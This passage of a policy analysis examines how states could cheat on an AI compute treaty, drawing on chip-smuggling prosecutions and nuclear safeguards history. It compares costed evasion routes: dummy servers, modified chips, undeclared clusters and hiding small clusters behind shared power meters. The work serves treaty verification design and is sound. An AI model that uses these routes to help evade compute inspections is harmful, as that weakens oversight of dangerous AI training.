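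Assuming a constant discovery rate probably overstates the chance of long-term detection, because some sites are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 45% chance of discovery each year and the other half only 5%. The average in the first year is still 25%, but 51% of the sites stay hidden for three years, compared with 42% at a constant rate. Inspectors find the badly hidden sites early, and most of those that remain are the ones their methods are worst at finding.

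The risk of discovery also changes over a site's life. If a new site has a 40% chance of being discovered in the year it is built and a 10% chance in each year it operates, it has a 60% chance of starting operation undiscovered and a 49% chance of then operating undiscovered for two years. A site finished before the treaty began would avoid the construction risk and have an 81% chance of operating undiscovered for the same two years. Inspectors who want to catch sites during construction would therefore need to start watching before the treaty takes effect.

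## What chip smuggling and nuclear safeguards show about how cheaters behave

Most known cheaters in chip smuggling and nuclear weapons programmes worked where inspectors were not looking and rarely tried to beat a technical test. The best-documented use of fake AI hardware was in a smuggling case involving the US server maker Supermicro. The fakes were crude and were meant to hide that the real servers had gone to China.

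### The Supermicro dummies

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The allegations appear in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

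Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. They say a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The front company then had to account for servers it no longer had. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put thousands of dummy servers where the company claimed to store the real ones. In an August 2025 audit, Supermicro's own compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

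Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. No court has yet tested the claim that they directed the scheme, and none has determined how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. Epoch AI assumes between half and all of that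 amount did. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its own rules, according to Gerut's *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026).

Dummies like these would fail as soon as an inspector tried to run them, but they cost very little compared with the servers they replaced. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers at $250,000 each. At that price, the 2,107 servers in the August count should have been worth about $530 million. At the $500 per chip assumed earlier, 2,107 dummies would cost less than $9 million.

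The deception was easier because the servers were supposed to be in storage, where nobody expected them to be running. A treaty that let states declare stored chips would have the same weakness unless inspectors powered up a random sample.

The alleged scheme depended more on people than on good workmanship. When Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold, Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the front company had enough data-centre space for its purchases. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* gives more detail from the indictment.

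The alleged false leases suggest that inspectors could compare a company's purchases with its buildings and power supply, without opening any boxes. Prosecutors say the front company could neither store nor use everything it bought, so this comparison would have given inspectors good reason to suspect it, however convincing the dummies were.

EconoTimes's account of five US smuggling prosecutions mentions dummies only in the Supermicro case. The others involved false buyers, misleading destinations and altered packaging. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from real equipment and relabelled it with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. This is the opposite of making a dummy, because it disguises a restricted chip as something inspectors would ignore.

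### A gap in Megaspeed's count

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is under suspicion partly because import records show more GPUs than a count of its hardware does. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that it imported about 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Epoch AI quotes a report that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing GPUs, about 50,000, are more than a third of the total, and Epoch AI estimates that they equal 111,000 H100s. Nobody has reported finding dummies at Megaspeed.

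The gap does not prove that anyone sent chips to China. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and others may have arrived after its count. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, $787 million would buy about 23,000 GPUs, which could account for nearly half the gap if they arrived after Nvidia's count. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

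Megaspeed denies smuggling. It said in December 2025 that US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed for resisting inspections, as reported in The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

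Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The case is still open. In a joint statement on 16 November, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that Commerce had begun investigating in 2024 and visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Justice now leads a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating possible corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

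The US investigation has lasted about two years, which would be far too slow for a treaty. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 111,000 H100e could reach a training ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in about nine months. An inspecting body would need an explanation within weeks.

The case also shows why a cheater might want dummies. Closing a gap of 50,000 chips would take 6,250 eight-chip dummies and cost about $25 million at $500 per chip. Epoch AI puts the original price of the missing hardware at about $1.7 billion. Comparing import records with a count can therefore catch an unprepared cheater, but one who expects the count can afford to fake it.

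### Where nuclear cheaters went

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which require them to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it. Baker reviewed about 50 years of these agreements and found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. A significant quantity is the amount the IAEA considers enough for one weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium, though critics say a weapon could need much less.

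States have cheated on nuclear commitments at undeclared sites. Baker counts seven that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. In four of them, the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities.

| State | What the state had not declared | Why the IAEA investigated |
|---|---|---|
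| Iraq | A weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities | Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors special UN powers |
| North Korea | Nuclear sites | US intelligence tips |
| Syria | A probable reactor | Western intelligence tips, after Israel had bombed it |
| Iran | Two facilities, and later a third | Intelligence tips about the first two; Iran reported the third shortly before Western governments revealed it |

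Intelligence tips were the main reason for investigating in three of the four states. The IAEA's own routine work was not the main reason in any of the four. In Iran's case, Baker finds it more convincing that US intelligence was the first to tell the IAEA about the first two sites, although public accounts usually credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing them.

Checks on declared material still helped. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted, a sign that its declaration was incomplete. The gap in Megaspeed's numbers is a similar clue, since it also came from comparing a record with a measurement.

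A 1987 treaty banned US and Russian intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors visited only declared facilities. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, the only allegation of serious secret cheating under the three US–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. Baker tentatively credits US monitoring, especially national technical means, with detecting the missile in time, although the accusation came about five years after development began.

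Baker's record ends in early 2023. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and for months afterwards the IAEA could not verify Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. If Iran secretly diverted a significant quantity of it, Baker's finding about declared material would no longer hold. But that would be weak evidence of how a state would cheat in peacetime, because Iran would have been trying to save its uranium from air strikes.

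### How Iraq changed the inspectors' job

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under IAEA inspection, and other governments found out only after defeating it in 1991. Inspectors had been visiting declared facilities while the secret programme went on in neighbouring buildings.

The original safeguards were not designed to find secret facilities. According to Baker, experts explain this by several assumptions that negotiators made in the early 1970s:

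- Intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them.
- Most states could not build everything they needed on their own.
- Governments would not accept inspectors with access to the whole country.
- The IAEA had no good way to look for hidden sites anyway.

Baker notes that the experts cite little evidence for these explanations. Still, the first assumption proved wrong in Iraq, and the others became less true over time. AI treaty negotiators could repeat the second mistake by assuming that secret chip factories will always be as impractical as they are today.

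After 1991, the IAEA started using powers it decided it already had. It required states to submit the designs of new facilities earlier, and it began using satellite images and environmental sampling, which looks for tiny traces of nuclear material. In the late 1990s, states began adopting Additional Protocols, which extend the original agreements. A state that adopts one must declare more of its nuclear activities, including equipment factories, some research and the other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, though the state can offer an alternative if it is unable to give access.

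The IAEA already had the formal power to demand special inspections of undeclared sites, but it rarely did so because in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. It did not use this power even after Israel bombed the suspected reactor in Syria. The wider access under an Additional Protocol is easier to use because visiting a site does not amount to an accusation. Members of an AI treaty might also hesitate to request challenge inspections, and routine access to the buildings around declared data centres could let inspectors visit them without implying an accusation.

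The reform seems to have worked, but it has had few real tests. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret facility for making nuclear material while under an Additional Protocol. In Iran, sampling at three suspected sites found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain, though inspectors went to at least some of those sites because of foreign tips. The new system is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

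Inspectors looking for AI chips would be at a big disadvantage compared with nuclear inspectors, because uranium can leave traces in a building after the equipment has gone and chips leave nothing similar. If a state had 24 hours to empty a room of 100 servers, inspectors might find only power cables and cooling pipes, which also have innocent uses. Chip inspectors would have an advantage in the supply chain, since production of advanced chips is much more concentrated than that of uranium or nuclear equipment.

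### How far past cases can predict AI cheating

Nuclear safeguards may themselves have driven cheaters to undeclared sites. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive declared material, but before the reform it had no comparable way to find a secret facility. Even a state that would have found diversion cheaper had good reason to build in secret. The record shows that states avoided the better-guarded route, but it isn't evidence that they would leave declared chips alone if inspectors had no good way to test them. Chip tests might be weak enough in the early years of an AI treaty to make substitution attractive.

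Successful diversion would also leave no public record. Suppose three states had each diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. The chance that all three escaped detection would be 0.1% if safeguards had a 90% chance of catching each one, and 34% if they had a 30% chance. An absence of known cases is therefore strong evidence that no state cheated only if the safeguards were likely to catch cheating.

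Baker gives other reasons to think that few secret nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. Nuclear weapons deter enemies and bring prestige only if other governments know about them, and new leaders have sometimes revealed old programmes. This is less reassuring for AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for years to find software vulnerabilities or design weapons without revealing it.

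Seven states is also a small sample. Even if the record is complete, finding no diversion among them is statistically compatible with as many as 35% of such states attempting it. At least two of the seven considered it. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Yugoslavia also expected to use material from its civilian facilities, but cancelled its programme before reaching that stage.

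The smuggling evidence has a different bias, because the documented cases come mainly from people who attracted the attention of investigators or journalists. Crude dummies are more likely than good ones to end up in an indictment, so the Supermicro case does not show that every smuggler's fakes are crude. The smugglers were also private companies and brokers. A state could cheat much more effectively, because it could employ specialist engineers, control the building and limit what inspectors saw.

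But a state would also have less need for fakes. The alleged smugglers had to convince Supermicro that its servers were still in Southeast Asia, or it would have stopped selling to them. A state with unreported old stock or its own chip factories could fill a hidden site without moving any of its declared chips. The state's greater skill at forgery would matter most if it had to take chips from its declared sites.

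A more basic problem is that no treaty has yet given anyone a reason to forge a chip's identity or alter its reports. US export officials mostly want to know whether the hardware is still where the buyer said it would be, and a dummy with the right sticker can be enough to convince them. A treaty that relied on chips' identities or reports would give cheaters that reason, so the absence of such forgeries today is weak evidence that they would be rare under one.

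Despite these problems, the smuggling and nuclear cases both support the prediction that early cheating on an AI treaty would mostly involve real chips in places that inspectors did not know about, with simple dummies as cover where a state had to take the chips from declared sites. The support is moderate. It is stronger than either case would give alone, because the two involve different technologies and different kinds of cheaters and so are unlikely to share all the same biases. The cases are much less useful for predicting how often states would modify chips, because neither field has had a system that relied on the chips' own reports.

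## Which route pays better, and under what conditions

Building an undeclared cluster usually works better than tampering with declared chips, provided the state has chips that inspectors cannot trace. The advantage is largest when an agreement begins. It shrinks as chip records improve, and it could disappear if inspectors came to rely on data from the declared chips themselves.

### How much computing a violation needs

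The number of chips a cheater needs depends on the treaty's ceiling for a single training run. At the rate given earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per H100 (40% of a peak of 10¹⁵), a run of *C* operations on *N* chips takes *C* ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Operations in the run | Time with 10,000 H100e | Time with 100,000 H100e | H100e needed to finish in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
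| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours | 39 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days | 390 |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days | 3,900 |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 290 days | 39,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that cap the size of training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, another proposal would ban those above 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at 10²⁷. The last two also limit the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path* sets that limit at 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly 10,000 H100s at peak, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10²⁰, roughly 100,000 H100s.

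The 740 days in the table come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, who uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, software efficiency and spending. If a run takes longer than *T*, a rival can start later with better chips, better methods or more money and still overtake it. At recent growth rates, *T* is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, yearly growth would be 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. As continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, which makes *T* about two years. It would therefore not be worth running a cluster of 10,000 H100e that needed almost eight years to reach 10²⁷.

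A state could break any of the three lower ceilings with a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁷ would require about 39,000 H100e. Satellites can find an unconcealed site of that size, but a determined state might be able to conceal it.

The smallest violation may not be worth committing, however. Scher and colleagues note that the public models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A secret run just above 10²⁴ would probably produce a weaker model than anyone can already download, at least until methods improve. A state would want to go much further, and in 740 days, 10,000 H100e could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times the training compute estimate that Rahman cites for OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ operations to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start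 of 2027.

All these chip counts could be too high by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100e by its speed in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses that faster rate to calculate that about 20,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ operations in 740 days. They would draw about 32 MW.

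Splitting a run across many small sites makes it more expensive, and the penalty grows with the size of the run. Using MIRI's simulator, Rahman estimated that hardware kept in groups of no more than 16 H100e would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The last tenfold increase in computing therefore raises the cost more than 120 times. The resulting model would also be worse, because each small group has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimated that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The largest published experiment with a run split this way used less than 10²⁴ operations, so the costs of the largest runs are very uncertain.

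### How the value depends on what everyone else does

Breaking a ceiling is much easier than gaining an advantage over other countries. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China would keep developing AI in data centres that both could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a state hiding 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reason is that progress depends heavily on compute. *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of research about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with 1% of the compute would be about 36 times slower.

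A fixed hidden stock also loses relative value if legal compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock tripled in 2025. Chips that make up 3% of the world total would fall to 1% after another year of such growth and to 0.3% after two.

Under a treaty that halts frontier training, honest members stop advancing, so even a slow secret project can overtake them. The same 10,000 hidden chips are therefore worth more under the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues than under Plan A, and states have more reason to hide a cluster. The draft's low ceiling also makes violations harder to find.

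### When declared chips could work for a hidden cluster

A small hidden cluster would be more valuable if declared chips could secretly do most of its work. Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that this is plausible for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Making and scoring the attempts takes most of the computation, and it looks much like ordinary use of a finished model, which a treaty may allow. The declared chips could make the attempts while the hidden ones did the learning.

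Clymer considers a developer with 5% of its compute in secret data centres. If it could use all its declared chips this way, the project would have 20 times the compute of the hidden cluster alone. He thinks training might then continue at close to normal efficiency, because studies suggest that a model can learn nearly as well from the most informative few percent of its attempts.

The gain depends on how much of the declared chips' work inspectors can account for. If a state hides a share *h* of its compute and inspectors cannot account for a share *u* of the rest, the secret project can use at most *h* + *u*(1 − *h*) of the state's total compute. For example, if a state has 2 million H100e, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates, and hides 100,000 of them, *h* is 5%.

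| Declared work that inspectors can account for | H100e available to the secret project |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 |
| 80% | 480,000 |
| 95% | 195,000 |
| 99% | 119,000 |

Clymer sets his target at 95% for this reason. Beyond that point, the declared chips add less than the hidden cluster already has.

The hidden cluster would also have to send updated versions of the secret model to the declared chips and get the results back. Inspectors could limit traffic into and out of the declared site, erase the chips' memory regularly, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the declared model produced it. Clymer originally wrote that nobody had demonstrated these measures to the standard required, then added that at least two were probably workable at short notice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway device intended to stop an operator from smuggling results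 out through monitored cables. The device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but it exists only as a design.

The argument applies less well to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for many models, because the chips must exchange far more data. Using both declared and undeclared chips also weakens a main advantage of an undeclared cluster, which is that the state can leave its declared chips alone, and it gives inspectors two places to find the same project.

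### The options compared at 10,000 chips

The table compares three ways for a state with a million declared chips to get 10,000 H100s for two years of prohibited work. The detection rates are illustrative, based on a 25% chance each year that inspectors find a hidden site and a 30% chance that a visual check exposes dummies. The power-on test and the test for modified chips each cover 300 randomly chosen chips a year.

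| | Dummies plus diversion | Modified chips in place | Undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending | $159m | $10.5m–$44m | $154m with old stock; $529m–$654m with bought chips |
| Chance of detection each year | 48% with visual checks; 96% with power-on tests | 26% if the test recognises one modified chip in ten; near zero if it recognises none | 25% |
| Delay | Nine weeks for the swap, plus the time to prepare a site | Unknown research time, then 20 person-years if done one by one | Weeks in a prepared building; perhaps a year or more in a new one |
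| Staff | About 50, plus the crew that makes the swap | Hardware specialists, plus any operators who must know | About 50 |
| Payoff | 10,000 chips out of sight, but none gained overall | 10,000 chips (9,000 if modified one by one) if inspectors trust the chips' reports | 10,000 chips in addition to the declared stock |
| New spending per chip-year of work before discovery | $14,000 with visual checks; $52,000 with power-on tests | $700–$3,300 at 26% detection | $10,000 with old stock; $35,000–$43,000 with bought chips |

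The last row assumes that the risk is constant and that discovery ends the work. Under those assumptions, an undeclared cluster would run for an average of 1.5 of the two years. A cluster of diverted chips would run for an average of 1.1 years if inspectors only looked at the dummies, and for less than four months if they switched the dummies on. The row's higher figure for modification is $44 million divided by the work of 9,000 chips, because altering 10,000 one by one would ruin a tenth of them.

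Modification looks like good value in the table only because the table assumes that inspectors trust the chips' own reports. If outside meters can account for all but 5% of the work of a million declared chips, the state can already hide about 50,000 chips' worth of prohibited work, so modifying 10,000 chips gains it nothing.

The low prices for old, diverted and modified chips also leave out what those chips could have earned from legal work. At $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips would earn about $350 million in two years. Including that income raises the cost of modification to between $360 million and $394 million. It raises the dummy option to $509 million and old stock to $504 million, both close to the lower price of a site filled with bought chips. A treaty might reduce the rental price by banning some of the work customers want, but cost alone would still be unlikely to decide which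 route a large government took, because the chance of discovery and the amount of usable computing matter more.

Parshall gives a simple rule for deciding whether any of this is worth the risk. A rational state cheats only if

*P*(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Over two years, the undeclared cluster has a 44% chance of being discovered, so cheating is worthwhile if the gain is at least 0.8 times the penalty. Swapping declared chips for dummies has a 72% chance of discovery if inspectors only look at them, and the gain must be at least 2.6 times the penalty. If inspectors run power-on tests, the gain must be about 700 times the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a verification system can deter members of an agreement without making every violation physically impossible, because they want their cheating to stay secret.

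However, the rule assumes that a state gains nothing if it is caught. A state caught after it finishes training can still keep a copy of the model. A training run can be short enough that this matters, since 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. If such a run would be discovered only after it ended, the penalty is the only deterrent.

### A state that imports its chips

An importing state does best with chips that its suppliers' records don't link to it. The main evidence that it could get such chips is smuggling into China, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Those chips are scattered among many companies, but if one government controlled them all and could connect them, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks at 40% utilization.

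A treaty would make further smuggling harder, but only a very large reduction would make the supply irrelevant. At a tenth of its estimated 2025 rate, smuggling would still supply 10,000 H100e in about 80 days and 39,000 in less than a year.

Swapping declared chips for dummies works poorly for a country with few chips. A country that declared 20,000 chips and diverted 10,000 would have dummies in half its slots, and inspectors who switched on five chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding one. If a country with a million chips diverted the same number, only one slot in 100 would hold a dummy. Hiding undeclared compute isn't easy for small importers either, because they are likely to attract attention if they buy large amounts of data-centre equipment.

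A country that imports its chips cannot order a foreign designer to leave out a safeguard, but it can look for a flaw in the chips it has bought. If every chip had the same flaw, the country could cheat without a hidden site. However, the manufacturer and other governments would be looking for that flaw too, and a firmware fix could suddenly end the advantage.

The undeclared cluster is therefore fairly clearly the better option for a large importer that already has smuggled stock. For an importer without any, its advantage is much weaker. Swapping would become the better option for that importer if exporters shared complete sales records and closed the smuggling routes, since the state would then have to take chips from the declared stock. Renting chips in a country outside the treaty might still be cheaper and safer than either route.

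### A state with its own chip factories

A state with its own chip factories can either hide part of their output or change the design of the chips it declares. China's expected output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100e. If inspectors could measure it only to within 1%, China could hide about 8,800 H100e a year within the margin of error. Half a year of hidden output would supply the 3,900 H100e needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 740 days, but collecting the 39,000 needed for 10²⁷ operations in the same time would take more than four years.

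Domestic chips have drawbacks for a secret run. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, does not expect Huawei to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. It puts China's production at 1–4% of US production even if Huawei keeps to that schedule. Epoch AI found that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Chinese developers have gained experience with domestic chips since then, but a government planning a secret run would probably still prefer foreign ones if it had enough.

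The balance is different for the United States, which would need TSMC's help to hide new production but is home to most leading chip designers. A secret feature in a new design would be in every chip made from it and add little to the cost of each, but the engineers involved could reveal it, and buyers in other countries could find it by taking the chips apart.

Hiding chip output looks more attractive for China, while compromising the design of declared chips is relatively more attractive for the United States. Overall, hiding output is moderately better because it does not depend on inspectors trusting the chips. Strict accounting of memory and wafers would reduce that advantage. If inspectors also relied heavily on the chips' own reports, compromising the design would become the better option for both countries.

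### The first months of an agreement

Building an undeclared cluster has the clearest advantage over swapping declared chips in the treaty's first months. The state can fill a site with chips it already owns before inspectors have a list to check them against, and it can finish construction before anyone has the right to visit. Under the earlier assumptions, a site completed in advance has an 81% chance of operating undiscovered for two years.

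Preparation could make the hidden stock very large. According to comments on the AI Futures Project's post, its median estimate is that a competent Chinese project might acquire 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for detection. That figure assumes a world with many more chips than today. At 40% utilization, the stock could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 19 days if it worked as a single cluster. Hiding one cluster of that size would be extremely difficult, so the project would have to train more slowly across several sites or use the chips mostly to run finished models.

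A state gains little from modified chips at this stage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to build into them. Falsifying a chip's reports does not help the state if inspectors do not yet rely on them.

Dummy chips are more useful, because inspectors may mostly just count chips at first. A state would need dummies to divert chips that it had to declare because a foreign seller had the invoices. It could then fill the same hidden site with old stock and the real chips that the dummies replaced. It would use the old stock first, since each dummy adds a chance of discovery at the declared site.

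Good records made before the agreement could make swapping declared chips pay better than hiding undeclared ones. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5% of chips to a building, which would leave a state few unlisted chips to use. The remaining 300,000 or so could still matter under a low compute ceiling, because they are thousands of times the number needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

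### A mature regime with good chip accounts

After several years of accurate chip accounting, a state that wants to start cheating has few chips to put in a hidden site. It would have to tamper with declared chips, so modifying them becomes the leading option if any check depends on data from the chips. Dummies would be a poor choice because inspectors would have had time to make power-on tests routine.

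Accurate records of new chips would not help inspectors find chips that a state hid at the beginning. If 5% of them failed each year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would still have about 7,700 working chips after five years. If software efficiency grew by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, each chip would be about 7.6 times as productive by then. The cluster could then do as much as 59,000 chips could at the start. Stricter limits on research might slow this efficiency growth.

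That growth in efficiency is the main threat to the mature regime. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as a dangerous training run requires less compute, the search for hidden sites will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones does. If monitoring of declared chips fails, inspectors still know where the chips are and can demand that the operator switch them off, which they can't do for a site they haven't found.

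Electricity data could help inspectors find small sites. Parshall calculates that a group of 16 H100s, including cooling, draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. A group with its own electricity meter would usually stand out, but one that shared a meter with a business using at least five times as much power would not, so inspectors would have to visit possible host businesses at random.

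Parshall estimates how many visits a year they would need in the United States for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, even if the evader hid small groups behind much larger businesses:

- about 40,000 for a run of 10²⁵ operations
- about 6,700 for 10²⁶
- about 800 for 10²⁷

Larger runs need more sites, so inspectors making random visits would find one sooner. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, which suggests that inspectors could make enough visits to find the two larger runs. But the calculation assumes that inspectors find hidden chips whenever they visit a site that has them, and that they can trust the electricity data. Both assumptions are more realistic for a government searching its own country for a private evader than for foreign inspectors investigating a government that controls the power company. A treaty would need meters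 that the suspected state could not falsify.

The ranking is therefore least reliable in a mature regime. Modification is probably the better route for a state that starts with no hidden chips, and the undeclared cluster is better for a state that has kept some hidden from the start. Cheap secret factories, or a sharp fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model, would move a state without hidden chips back towards hidden sites.

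### On-chip and external verification

On-chip checks make diverted chips less useful, while external checks make modified chips less useful. A regime with only one kind of check would therefore push cheaters towards the route that check doesn't address.

One on-chip check uses the timing of a chip's replies to calculate the farthest it could be from a trusted server. Rahman argues that if manufacturers built this into a large enough share of chips, a network of hidden sites would be exposed, either because the chips' replies revealed their locations or because many chips stopped replying at once. Another check gives each chip a licence that expires unless the treaty body renews it. A chip moved to a secret site would eventually stop working, unless the state had disabled the licence check.

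If the state could break the lock, the extra cost would be modest. At the chip-modification prices given earlier, unlocking 10,000 chips would add $10.5 million to $44 million to the $159 million for dummies and a hidden site. So locks would deter diversion mainly if they were impossible to break or took years to break, and the added expense would be much less of a deterrent. Locks would also have no effect on old chips sold without them.

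External devices also work with old hardware, but they no longer cover a chip once it leaves the building. A regime that relied on them would need good control over which chips leave, and Harack and colleagues note that even routine replacement of broken chips poses a risk unless an inspector oversees it.

Using both kinds of check would leave a state with no easy way to cheat with its declared chips. Harack and colleagues think a state could plausibly steal one of the secret keys that a security system depends on, given enough time. They consider it much less feasible to break several parallel systems, such as those in the chips, network switches and monitoring devices, without setting off an alarm. The state would then again do better with undeclared chips, if it had any left.

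## How to divide effort between checking chips and looking for hidden ones

Even if hidden compute is the more likely form of cheating, inspectors should not spend their whole budget looking for it. If nobody checked declared chips, a state could remove or alter them at almost no risk. The forecast that cheaters would prefer hidden clusters depends on declared chips being checked, so inspectors should consider how a cheater would respond to the way they divide their budget.

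### How nuclear inspectors list and rank routes

The IAEA plans its inspections with acquisition path analysis, a structured way of working out the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire nuclear material for a weapon (IAEA 2014). A path counts as plausible if it could yield a significant quantity within five years. The IAEA does not judge whether the state intends to follow any path in this analysis, so inspectors can prepare for cheating without accusing anyone of it.

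A state can cheat by a path that uses both declared and secret sites. In the IAEA's example, a state diverts uranium from a declared plant, makes it into targets at a secret one, irradiates them in a declared research reactor and extracts the plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors set an objective for each step, because detecting any one step exposes the whole path. A state that leaves dummy chips at a declared site and runs the real ones at a secret site also uses both kinds of site.

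The table applies four types of step from the nuclear method to AI chips.

| Type of step | Nuclear example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Taking uranium from a declared plant | Taking chips from a declared data centre |
| Misuse of a declared site | Irradiating secret targets in a declared reactor | Running prohibited work on modified chips |
| Undeclared import | Buying uranium in secret | Smuggling chips |
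| Secret processing | Extracting plutonium at a hidden plant | Running an undeclared cluster or a secret factory |

The IAEA puts more effort into some paths than others. According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, it considers how quickly the state could complete a path, what the state is technically able to do, how well inspectors can address each step, and how many paths a single objective covers. The last factor matters a great deal for AI chips. For example, checking everything that leaves a data centre could expose chips that had been swapped for dummies, sold illegally or falsely reported as sent for destruction.

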